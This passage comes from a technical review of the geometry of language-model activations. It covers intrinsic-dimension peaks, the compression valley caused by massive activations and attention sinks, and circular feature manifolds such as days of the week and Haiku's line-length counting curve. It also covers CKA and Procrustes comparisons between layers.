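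Real activations have this problem, as Luisto's GPT-2 token embeddings did. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, cite earlier work suggesting that a few "rogue dimensions" may dominate cosine similarity, and a finding that anisotropy in GPT-style models is highest in the middle layers.

### The peak in intrinsic dimension

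Valeriani and colleagues mainly studied transformers trained on proteins and images, and they averaged the activations over each sequence. In three protein models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters, intrinsic dimension rose in the first third of the layers to peaks of about 20, 25 and 32. It then fell to a long plateau between 5 and 7 before rising again near the output. Intrinsic dimension also peaked early in the image models. In the two larger ones, it then fell to about 22 before rising to a second, lower peak.

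Valeriani and colleagues also measured how often an activation's nearest neighbours belonged to the same class. For evolutionary families of proteins, this share was about 0.8 on the plateau and 0.4 in the last layer. In the image models, it was highest about 40 percent of the way through, near the minimum in intrinsic dimension after the first peak. They therefore recommended choosing the layer where intrinsic dimension reaches this minimum. They also ran preliminary tests of language models on a set of film-review sentences. GPT-2-XL showed no second peak like the one in the image models. Llama-2-70B had three peaks, and neighbours most often shared a sentiment label at the first minimum.

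In a more thorough test of language models, Cheng and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of activations in five models with about 7 billion parameters each (OPT, Llama-3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral). They used the activations at the last token of 20-token passages from novels, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of texts. Intrinsic dimension was in the tens, although the activations had 4,096 entries. In four of the models, it rose from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second, usually smaller peak near the output.

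Two controls suggest that the main peak comes from processing language. First, Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each collection, which keeps the word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning, and intrinsic dimension stayed low in every layer. Second, they measured Pythia at different stages of training, and the peak grew over time. They describe the peak as absent from untrained models, but the earliest Pythia checkpoint for which they list settings had already trained for 512 of 143,000 steps. Valeriani and colleagues measured an image model before any training, and its profile was flat.

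The peak also coincided with a change in what probes could read:

- **Surface features.** Accuracy at recovering the length of the sentence began to fall sharply at or just before the start of the peak. Accuracy at detecting particular words fell early too, then partly recovered after the peak.
- **Grammar and meaning.** Probes for swapped words, out-of-place words and reversed clauses reached their best or nearly best accuracy within the peak.
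- **Transfer to other tasks.** Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments also levelled off within the peak.

Accuracy on grammar, meaning and the two transfer tasks stayed high in later layers, even though intrinsic dimension had fallen. A layer therefore doesn't need a high intrinsic dimension to hold this information, but the peak in intrinsic dimension marks roughly where it becomes available.

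Cheng and colleagues also compared the peak's position and height with how well each model predicted each collection of texts. Prediction tended to be better when the peak started in an earlier layer. The rank correlation between the starting layer and average next-token surprisal, which is lower when prediction is better, was 0.65. Higher peaks also tended to go with better prediction, but that correlation was weaker (−0.46) and not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Both correlations rest on 15 combinations of five models and three collections, and the three results from each model are not independent.

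In protein and image models, the most meaningful layers came after the peak, whereas in language models grammar and meaning became readable during it. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of this difference to method. Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and compared nearest neighbours, whereas Cheng and colleagues used the last token and trained probes. A trained probe can ignore directions unrelated to the property it predicts, but every direction affects which neighbours are nearest. If a layer represents sentiment along one direction and many unrelated features along others, a probe could predict sentiment well even though neighbouring texts often differ in sentiment.

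Later measurements broadly support a rise and fall in intrinsic dimension, though the depth and height of the peak vary. Doimo, Serra and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension at the last token of multiple-choice exam questions in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024). In Llama-3-8B, it rose from 2.5 after the first attention block to a peak near layer 16. The peak was 14 when the prompt contained only the question and 16.5 when it also contained five solved examples. Llama-2-7B had no peak, although the clustering of its activations changed in a similar way. Mabrok estimated the intrinsic dimension of six small models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, at 1 to 3 percent of d, which would be about 8 to 23 in a model with d = 768.

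Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*, used the profile to design a model. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Wang and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension in models with 3.4 and 8 billion parameters rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle-to-deep layers and then declined gradually. They gave the deeper layers fewer but larger experts, keeping the amount of computation almost the same. On nine benchmarks, their design averaged 52.0 in the smaller model and 56.9 in the larger one, compared with 51.4 and 56.0 for the better of two uniform designs. Their design divided the layers into only two groups, so a simple rule to use larger experts in deeper layers could have produced the same model without measuring intrinsic dimension.

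### The compression valley

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in the same part of the network. In *Layer by Layer*, they measured the entropy of all the token activations within a text. This is the logarithm of the entropy form of effective rank, except that it uses the raw activations rather than their deviations from the average. In GPT-style models, the entropy dropped in the middle layers and recovered later, which they called a "compression valley". The entropy changed much less in BERT, which is trained to fill in missing words. Image models trained to predict the next part of an image also had the valley, so the researchers attributed it to the training objective rather than to language.

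Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the valley to the first token of the text, often a special marker that opens every text. In six models from five families, the length of this token's activation grew 1,000- to 10,000-fold, typically within the first few layers. Researchers call such extreme values *massive activations*. At the same layers, entropy fell below 0.5 bits and many attention heads began to put much of their weight on the first token, a pattern called an *attention sink*.

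A short calculation explains the fall in entropy. Let M be the squared length of the first activation, R the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and c = M/R. The direction of the first activation captures all of M and some fraction α of R, depending on how closely the other activations align with it. The best single direction captures at least as much, so its share of the total is:

share of the largest direction ≥ (c + α) / (c + 1)

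Suppose a text has 100 tokens, the first with an activation of length 1,000 and the rest with activations of length 10. Then M is 1,000,000, R is 9,900 and c is about 101. Even if α is zero, one direction has 99 percent of the total. If the activations are all perpendicular to one another, the participation ratio is 1.02, and leaving out the first token raises it to 99. Centring would not help, because subtracting the average barely changes an activation so much longer than the others.

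Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the bound was nearly exact in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, and that the first token's length contributed far more than its alignment with the others. To test the explanation, they removed what the first layer's feed-forward block added to the first token in Llama-3-8B. The token's activation then stayed at most twice as long as the others, the attention sink disappeared, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. Some other models develop massive activations in several stages, and in those models the valley disappeared only when the researchers removed every stage.

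Later work suggests that the change is sudden. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations emerge within a single layer and then keep a stable direction. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar change in Evo, a DNA model, whose effective rank was highest at layers 9 and 10 and collapsed at layer 11 as the first token's activation surged.

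### How the peak and the valley can both be real

Cheng and colleagues and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues both studied Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B. In these models, the peak in intrinsic dimension falls mostly within the layers where entropy is low. But the two studies' measurements differ in two ways, and either difference could explain the apparent conflict.

Local and global measures respond differently to outliers. Adding a single distant point to a cloud of 10,000 changes very few of the neighbour ratios, so the TwoNN estimate barely changes, but the same point can reduce effective rank to nearly 1. Results also depend on which tokens are used. Cheng and colleagues used the last token of each text, which leaves the first token out of the cloud.

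| Study | Points in the cloud | Measure | Pattern with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Last token of each text | Intrinsic dimension | Peak, usually in the early-to-middle layers |
| Valeriani and colleagues | Average over each sequence | Intrinsic dimension | Early peak, then a fall |
| Skean and colleagues | All tokens of one text | Entropy | Valley in the middle layers |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | All tokens of one text, including the first | Entropy | Valley from about 20 to 85 percent of depth |

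The choice of tokens seems to matter most for the valley. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) compared activations at the same position across 262,144 sentences in Llama 3.2-1B. It found higher entropy in deeper layers and did not mention a valley, but it estimated entropy by a different method. Entropy also rose with the number of preceding tokens before levelling off, so measurements at the 4th and 400th tokens of a text are not directly comparable.

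The valley is therefore weak evidence that the model discards information about the text in its middle layers. When every text opens with the same marker, the activation at that marker is the same in every text, because it cannot depend on later tokens. If this one activation causes the low entropy, the entropy does not show how much the others vary. Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers usually gave better features than the last layer on 32 tasks such as classifying and clustering texts, by 2 to 16 percent on average. Scott and colleagues compared activations for the same word in two senses, such as the bank of a river and a bank that holds money. In three language models, the two activations differed most in the middle layers and became more similar later, even though the model's predictions differed most at the end.

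Massive activations still affect the computation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that a head which attends mostly to the first token adds almost nothing to the other positions, so attention sinks limit how much the middle layers mix information between tokens. But attention and feed-forward blocks take a normalised copy of the stream as input. In that copy, the first token's vector no longer has thousands of times the length of the others, so the calculation above would not force a valley. Valeriani and colleagues and Doimo and colleagues took their measurements after normalisation, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured the stream itself, so two studies of the same layer may describe different sets of vectors.

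### Changes during training

Models acquire these patterns at different stages of training. In two Pythia models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that massive activations, attention sinks and the valley appeared together at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and remained. Changes in effective rank continue much longer. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed the last token of each text through the pretraining of OLMo and Pythia models, mainly at the final layer, using the entropy form of effective rank on centred activations. They found three phases:

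1. Effective rank collapsed while the learning rate was still rising, and the models produced repetitive text.
2. It then grew two- to threefold. During this phase, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of word sequences in the training data.
3. Finally, the variance became concentrated in fewer directions. The match with word sequences levelled off or declined slightly, while accuracy on factual questions improved most.

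These phases were not visible in the prediction error, which fell steadily throughout. They also appeared at intermediate layers. Li and colleagues note that further training may bring more rounds of expansion and contraction.

Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that the intrinsic dimension of a Pythia model increased at every layer over the course of training. Both teams used the last token, so the choice of token cannot explain why effective rank fell late in training while intrinsic dimension kept growing. This comparison supports the idea that local and global dimension can move in opposite directions better than the depth profiles do, although the teams used different texts and checkpoints.

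Training after pretraining changes the shape again, in ways that depend on the method. Li and colleagues report that effective rank grew when models learned from example answers or from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. These models did better on data like their training data but became less robust on other data. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, reduced effective rank and made the models' answers less varied. These correlations do not establish that the change in shape caused the change in behaviour. Doimo and colleagues saw a similar expansion in Llama-3-8B, whose peak intrinsic dimension rose from 14 to 21 after they fine-tuned it on exam questions.

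A direction can account for much of the variance without being important to the model. Li and colleagues tested this on four-choice science questions, where OLMo-2-7B scored 97.0 percent. Removing the 10 directions with the most variance lowered the score only to 96.6 percent, and removing the top 50 left it at 97.0. Keeping only the top 10 reduced it to 15.5 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, and keeping only the top 50 gave 30.8 percent. Most of what the model needed for these questions lay in directions that contribute little to effective rank. A truth direction could likewise matter to a model's answers while barely affecting any measure of the overall shape.

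## Features that lie on curves and surfaces

A truth direction reduces a feature to one number, which doesn't work for days of the week. On a line with Monday at 1 and Sunday at 7, Sunday is the farthest day from Monday, even though the two are consecutive. Reordering the days or changing their spacing doesn't help, because a line has two ends and the week has none. On a circle, each day can lie between the day before it and the day after it. If k is the number of the day, its coordinates on a circle of radius 1 are (cos(360°k/7), sin(360°k/7)), and consecutive days are 0.87 apart, including Sunday and Monday.

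A circle also suits calendar arithmetic. Moving forward two days is a rotation by two-sevenths of a full turn, or about 103 degrees, whatever the starting day, and a layer can rotate a vector by multiplying it by a matrix. Researchers call a curve or surface along which a concept varies a *feature manifold*.

### Features that need more than one dimension

Two coordinates alone don't make a feature two-dimensional in an interesting sense, since they might be two separate features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore defined when a feature is *irreducible*. A feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two parts, a and b, that meet one of these conditions:

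- **Separable:** a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).
- **Mixture:** the points fall into two groups that don't overlap, and b is zero throughout one of them.

Latitude and longitude might form a separable feature. The breed of a dog would be a mixture if each breed had its own axis, because only one breed is active at a time. A unit circle is not separable, because when the first coordinate is 1 the second must be 0, and no rotation removes this kind of dependence.

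Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two scores. The separability index is the least information that one part gives about the other under any rotation. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow straight band. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced, the band can cover only two, or 29 percent. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

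Engels and colleagues searched for such features with *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few vectors in a large dictionary. When an autoencoder has to rebuild a circle this way, it tends to learn many vectors spread around the circle, with high cosine similarity between neighbours. The researchers therefore grouped the dictionary vectors by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, this revealed circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century, which ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 groups on a combination of the two scores. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. Few other groups were interpretable, and it is unclear whether multi-dimensional features are rare or the method missed them.

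They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. In each prompt, they moved the activation at the day or month to another point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended on the point's angle. Mistral also placed "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday than it placed "Monday".

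But a circle isn't enough for calendar arithmetic. GPT-2 has the circles but correctly answered only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions. The interventions also don't show that the larger models find the answer by rotating around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition. When asked which month is six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February.

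The model combines the two inputs at the last token of the question in layer 18, but a circle for the answer cannot be read reliably there until layers 22 to 25. Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activation from the sum "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it complete a sum with 14, or sometimes 114. On questions that were too hard for the model, such as which month is twenty months after October, copying showed that it had still computed the right sum in 63 percent of cases. Much of the addition depended on 28 neurons, which are single entries in the middle of the feed-forward block. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent.

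The sum lies on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and the circle with period 10 gives the last digit. Llama-3.1-8B therefore computes with circular features, but it does not add on the circles of 7 days or 12 months. Both studies can be right, because Engels and colleagues intervened where the model reads the name of the day, and Feucht and colleagues examined where it adds. The result covers one model and only questions that involve counting forward.

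### How a model counts the characters in a line

The most detailed study of a feature manifold, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Many documents break lines at a fixed width, so a model that predicts text has to predict the breaks too. It receives tokens rather than characters, and the input doesn't state the width. In one of the paper's examples, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. If the next word is "aluminum", the word and the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. If the next word is "tin", the line reaches 46 characters and the word fits.

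Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability at every width. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the number of characters so far in the line with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers averaged the layer 2 activations separately for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than lying along a single "character count" direction. Capturing 95 percent of their variance took six principal components. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, like a coiled thread, but it winds through about six dimensions.

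Ten features from a large dictionary cover this curve. Each is active over a range of counts, such as about 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. At most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. The ten features alone reproduced the curve closely. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location.

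The model also represents the width of each completed line on a second curve, at the newline token. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call *boundary heads*, compare positions on the two curves. In a simplified version, suppose both quantities lie on circles, with 2 degrees per character. For count i and width k, the inner product of the current token's query and the newline's key is then cos(2°(k − i)), which is highest when the line is full. If the head first rotates the count by 16 degrees, the inner product is highest with eight characters left, so the head puts the most weight on the newline at that point, whatever the line width.

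This would not work if each quantity were a single number, because the only product available would be count times width, which does not determine how many characters are left. The product is 2,100 for a count of 42 and a width of 50, and 9,200 for a count of 92 and a width of 100, although both lines have eight characters left.

The output of a single boundary head indicates the number of remaining characters only imprecisely, since it is similar for 5 characters and for 17. The model uses several heads with different rotations. Each head's output varies almost along a line, and the sum of the outputs traces a two-dimensional curve on which different numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced.

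In its late layers, Haiku represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A plane can then separate the combinations in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't. On real text, a classifier built from this plane predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of its errors came from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word.

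Many attention heads together produce the curve for the character count. Each important head in the first layer attends mainly to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output is roughly the number of tokens times four characters, adjusted for long or short tokens. Each head's output lies nearly along a ray, and the sum of these outputs traces a curve. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

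Gurnee and colleagues tested the account in three ways:

- **Removing the subspace.** When they set the count subspace to zero in one early layer, prediction became much worse where the next token was a newline, but changed little elsewhere. They compared this with removing random subspaces of the same size.
- **Changing the count.** At the end of the "aluminum" text, they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Doing so within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.
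- **Creating an illusion.** Some counting heads also respond to "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to code. Inserting it into the text drew their attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that were highly disruptive came mostly from code.

The illusion is good evidence for the account, because Gurnee and colleagues predicted the failure from what they knew about the heads. They did not explain how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles words made of several tokens. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari studied a small transformer trained to break lines at one fixed width. The counting curve emerged at the same time as accurate line breaks. Removing the curve's subspace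 had no effect early in training, but did increasing damage as the curve formed.

### Why the curve ripples

The representations of neighbouring counts must be far enough apart for later layers to distinguish them. Placing 150 distinguishable counts on a single line would require some very long activations, and normalisation would remove most of the differences in length. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through a few dimensions is a compromise between the two.

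Suppose that a model should represent positions on a circle so that each is similar to its near neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. That takes many dimensions, but a model could approximate it with five. One coordinate is constant, two trace one cycle around the circle, and two trace two cycles. If all of them have equal weight, the cosine similarity of two positions separated by an angle θ is (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5:

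| Separation | Similarity on a plain circle | Similarity in five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 36° | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 72° | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 108° | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| 144° | −0.81 | 0.00 |
| 180° | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The extra cycles make similarity fall faster near zero separation. Positions 10 degrees apart are about 40 percent farther apart in five dimensions than on the plain circle. But at larger separations, similarity goes negative and then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern, called *ringing*, in Haiku's representations of character counts, where the extra cycles appear as ripples in the curve. They also found ripples in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, in which each point attracted its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled the others.

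The ringing can also be explained by superposition, as interference between ten separate feature directions squeezed into six dimensions, like the overlaps in the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues. Gurnee and colleagues regard describing the count by which features are active, and how strongly, as equivalent to describing it as a position on a curve. The curve is simpler here, because one rotation replaces a long list of interactions between features. But it was hard to find directly. They had first tried probes and interventions without the features and made little progress, partly because they did not know that the count and the line width were separate quantities. Searching for a curve directly is also much harder for concepts that have no obvious numerical scale.

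### How general such curves are

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They used four tasks: how deeply brackets are nested, how far Python code is indented, the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of a number. They averaged the activations for each value and counted the principal components needed for 90 percent of the variance among the averages:

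| Quantity | Best probe score on new data, across models | Components needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 53–57% accuracy | 1 |
| Table column | 98–100% accuracy | 1 |
| Indentation | 94–95% accuracy | 2–3 |
| Table row | 75–82% accuracy | 1–4 |
| Order of magnitude | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

Bassi and Tomar treat bracket depth and table columns as replications of the counting curve, but the evidence for brackets is weak. In Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 has its own direction, while depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, so the single component mostly separates "no nesting" from the rest. The bracket probe also scored at least 99 percent on its training data, far above its score on new data. More generally, if one component accounts for 90 percent of the variance, the averages lie close to a straight line, whereas the character counts needed six components for a similar share. Gurnee and colleagues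 did find rippled curves for table rows and columns in Haiku.

Bassi and Tomar suggest that clean curves appear when the token itself determines the value. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their results for brackets, since the same closing bracket can occur at any depth. Their results for attention heads varied between models. In Qwen3-4B, some heads rearranged the indentation levels far more than any head in the Gemma models, while keeping them in order. Heads that rearranged orders of magnitude just as strongly did not keep them in order. Swapping the three main directions between tokens with different values made the probes much less accurate, but Bassi and Tomar did not test whether it changed the models' output.

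*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) examined several ordered concepts in a pretrained language model and found that each had its own subspace, which suggests that they do not share one direction for "more". The order was clearest for adjectives of size, which ran from diminutives to "enormous" and "gigantic".

Looking at a plot and recognising a circle is not a strict test, because other shapes might fit as well. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, proposed a way to compare candidates. Each candidate shape specifies how far apart any two labels should be. If dates run from 0 to 1 over the year, 1 January and 31 December are almost 1 apart on a line but almost 0 apart on a circle. The method finds the linear projection of the activations, here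 to three dimensions, whose distances best match the ideal ones. It then scores the projection on new examples:

stress = Σ (projected distance − ideal distance)² / Σ (ideal distance)²

For one pair with an ideal distance of 2 and a projected distance of 1.8, the stress is 0.04 / 4 = 0.01. Lower is better. Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes on prompts that gave facts about three people and asked which of them met some condition. In the five models trained to follow instructions, the best shapes at the end of the prompt were:

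| What varies | What the question asks | Best shape |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Who did something first | Circle |
| Date | Who was born in a given season | Separate clusters |
| Year of a historical event | Who is oldest | Semicircle |
| Frequency of an activity | Who does it most often | Line with logarithmic spacing |
| Length of an event | Whose event ends first | Line with logarithmic spacing |
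| Time of day | Who did something last | Circle, in four of the five models |

The same dates formed a circle for some questions and clusters for others, so a shape can depend on the task as well as the concept. A sphere fitted the representations of cities around the world better than a flat map did. To test whether the subspaces affected the model's answers, Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the first-layer activations of Llama-3.2-3B at the date. Noise in two dimensions of the fitted subspace reduced the model's accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

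The table's ranking of shapes is uncertain. Several shapes often had similar stress, and Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 rounds of resampling to identify a single best shape for each task. They suggest that models may use several shapes at once. The logarithmic spacing may come from their test examples, which were spaced logarithmically. Three models without instruction training each had a different best shape for historical years, though none of them answered more than 8 percent of those questions correctly.

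### Where the shapes come from

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces many of these shapes to a regularity in text. Once we adjust for how common each word is, how often two months appear near each other depends mostly on the interval between them. For example, June and July appear together about as often as November and December. This is a *translation symmetry*, because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves the statistic unchanged.

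The argument is exact for word embeddings, older and simpler models that give each word one fixed vector. These models learn from a table of how much more often each pair of words appears together than expected by chance. The coordinates of the word vectors are the main eigenvectors of this table, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. If each entry in the table depends only on how far apart the two words are around a cycle, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves.

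Four seasons are enough to show the effect. Suppose that the table gives each season a score of 1 with itself, 0.4 with each neighbouring season and 0 with the opposite one. Subtracting the average score of 0.45 leaves one pair of waves with an eigenvalue of 1 and one faster wave with an eigenvalue of 0.2. The resulting vectors are:

| Season | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
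|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.71 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.71 | −0.22 |
| Autumn | −0.71 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Winter | 0 | −0.71 | −0.22 |

The first two coordinates place the seasons around a circle in the right order, and the third adds a small ripple. Adding 0.45 back to the inner products reproduces the table. For spring and summer, the inner product is −0.05, which gives 0.4. When the score falls off smoothly with distance, slower waves have larger eigenvalues, so a two-dimensional plot shows a plain circle and ripples appear only in further dimensions. A sequence that doesn't wrap around, such as historical years, gives an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found that word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models closely match these predictions.

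The account also explains why linear probes can recover a number from a curve. A weighted sum of sine and cosine waves can approximate a steadily rising line, and the error shrinks with more waves. The high R² for Haiku's character counts is therefore not evidence of a single count direction. The same flexibility may contribute to the close scores in the comparison of shapes, since one rippled curve can look like a circle in one projection and nearly straight in another.

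Karkada and colleagues then removed all counts of two months appearing together from the Wikipedia statistics. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order (they left out "May" because it has other meanings). Other words still carried information about the order. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but non-seasonal words such as "one" to "seventeen" were not.

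The proofs do not cover language models, whose activations depend on context. In one example, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month. Character counts are even further from what the proofs cover, because no word in the text stands for "42 characters so far" and the model has to compute the count before it can represent it. The counting curve still ripples for a similar mathematical reason.

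### Whether curves contradict the linear representation hypothesis

Engels and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that every feature is one-dimensional and that an activation is a sum of a few active features. They reject only the first. In their version, an activation is still a sum, but each feature has a small subspace instead of a single direction, and these subspaces are nearly perpendicular. The days of the week form a circle, and their representation is linear in the sense that the circle lies in a plane, which a probe can find with two weighted sums of the activation's coordinates.

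Much of the evidence fits this broader hypothesis. The boundary heads compare counts by multiplying them by matrices, and a plane separates the words that fit on a line from those that don't. Engels and colleagues leave open whether models use any representation in a way that requires it to be non-linear.

The broader version drops a useful requirement of Park and colleagues' subspace sense, that steps be parallel. On the circle of days, the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point in nearly opposite directions, 154 degrees apart, so no single vector moves every day forward by one. This is one reason researchers have begun to steer along curves, which Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) describes as more precise than adding a straight vector.

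The broader version also risks being true of almost anything. Any seven points fit in a six-dimensional subspace, so finding the days of the week in some subspace means little. The claim is informative only when the subspace has far fewer dimensions than the points could span, as with seven days in two dimensions or 150 character counts in about six. The orders of magnitude that Bassi and Tomar studied are a weaker case. Their nine values can span at most eight dimensions once the average is removed, and capturing 90 percent of the variance still took four or five.

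## How far and in what direction each layer moves a representation

Intrinsic dimension and effective rank describe one layer at a time, and two layers can have the same values of both but arrange the same texts quite differently. To find out what changes between layers, researchers either compare the full set of activations at one layer with the set at another, or follow a single activation through the network and measure its path.

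### Comparing two layers as wholes

Suppose we run n texts through a model and keep one activation per text at each of two layers. This gives two tables of numbers, X and Y, with one row per text. After we subtract the average row from each table, *linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA) is:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. We can also compute CKA by listing the inner products between all pairs of texts at each layer, then taking the cosine similarity between the two lists. CKA is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if the two layers have no linear relationship. Rotating a layer's activations leaves their inner products unchanged, and doubling every activation multiplies the inner products by four, so neither affects CKA.

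*Procrustes alignment* finds the rotation R that brings one layer's representations, X, as close as possible to the other's, Y, by minimising ‖XR − Y‖ (reflections also count as rotations here). It splits the change between layers into that rotation and a remainder that no rotation can explain. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) compares the rotation to turning a whole Rubik's cube for a better view, and the remainder to turning one face, which changes the puzzle.

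*Nearest-neighbour overlap* is the share of each text's k nearest neighbours at one layer that are still among its k nearest at another. With n texts, the overlap between unrelated layers averages k/(n − 1). Valeriani and colleagues linked the rise and fall of intrinsic dimension to changes in which texts are neighbours.

The three measures respond differently to the same change. In the table below, four texts start at the corners of a rectangle, (±2, ±1). The remainder is a share of the second layer's total squared length, and the overlap uses one neighbour per text.

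| Change between layers | CKA | Procrustes remainder | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate everything by 90° | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Double everything | 1 | 0.25 | 100% |
| Triple the second coordinate | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0% |

CKA is sensitive to outliers. Suppose four texts lie at 1, 1, −1 and −1 along a line at one layer, and at 1, −1, 1 and −1 at another. The two arrangements are unrelated, so CKA is 0. Adding a fifth text at 10 in both layers raises CKA to 0.91, although the other four match no better than before. The massive activations described earlier are outliers of this kind. If the cloud includes the first token of a text, that token alone can bring CKA close to 1 between any two layers where its vector is thousands of times longer than the others.

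Small samples also inflate CKA. A hundred random activations of equal length in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so their inner products are nearly the same at any two layers, and CKA is about 0.98 even if the layers are unrelated. Procrustes alignment has the same problem, because some rotation will bring one such set close to any other. The study of deductive reasoning guarded against this by fitting the rotation on one set of examples and applying it to another.

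CKA can also compare a layer's representations of two sets of texts. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used it on activations from the same mathematics problems in six languages to find the layers where the activations were most similar across languages. The depth of these layers varied between models.

### Why a rotation matters

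CKA treats a layer's representation and a rotated copy of it as identical. This makes sense if the whole model rotates together, since *ARO* (2026) explains that a model that normalises by the root mean square gives exactly the same output when one rotation is applied to the embeddings, every layer and the unembedding matrix. But if activations rotate between layers 10 and 11 while the unembedding matrix stays fixed, their relation to the output changes. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) points out that CKA and similar measures cannot detect this change, because they compare layers only with each other.

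A probe also has a fixed direction. In the rectangle example, a probe that reads the first coordinate gives ±2 before the rotation and ±1 after it. The new values come from the original second coordinate, so the probe fails completely even though CKA is 1.

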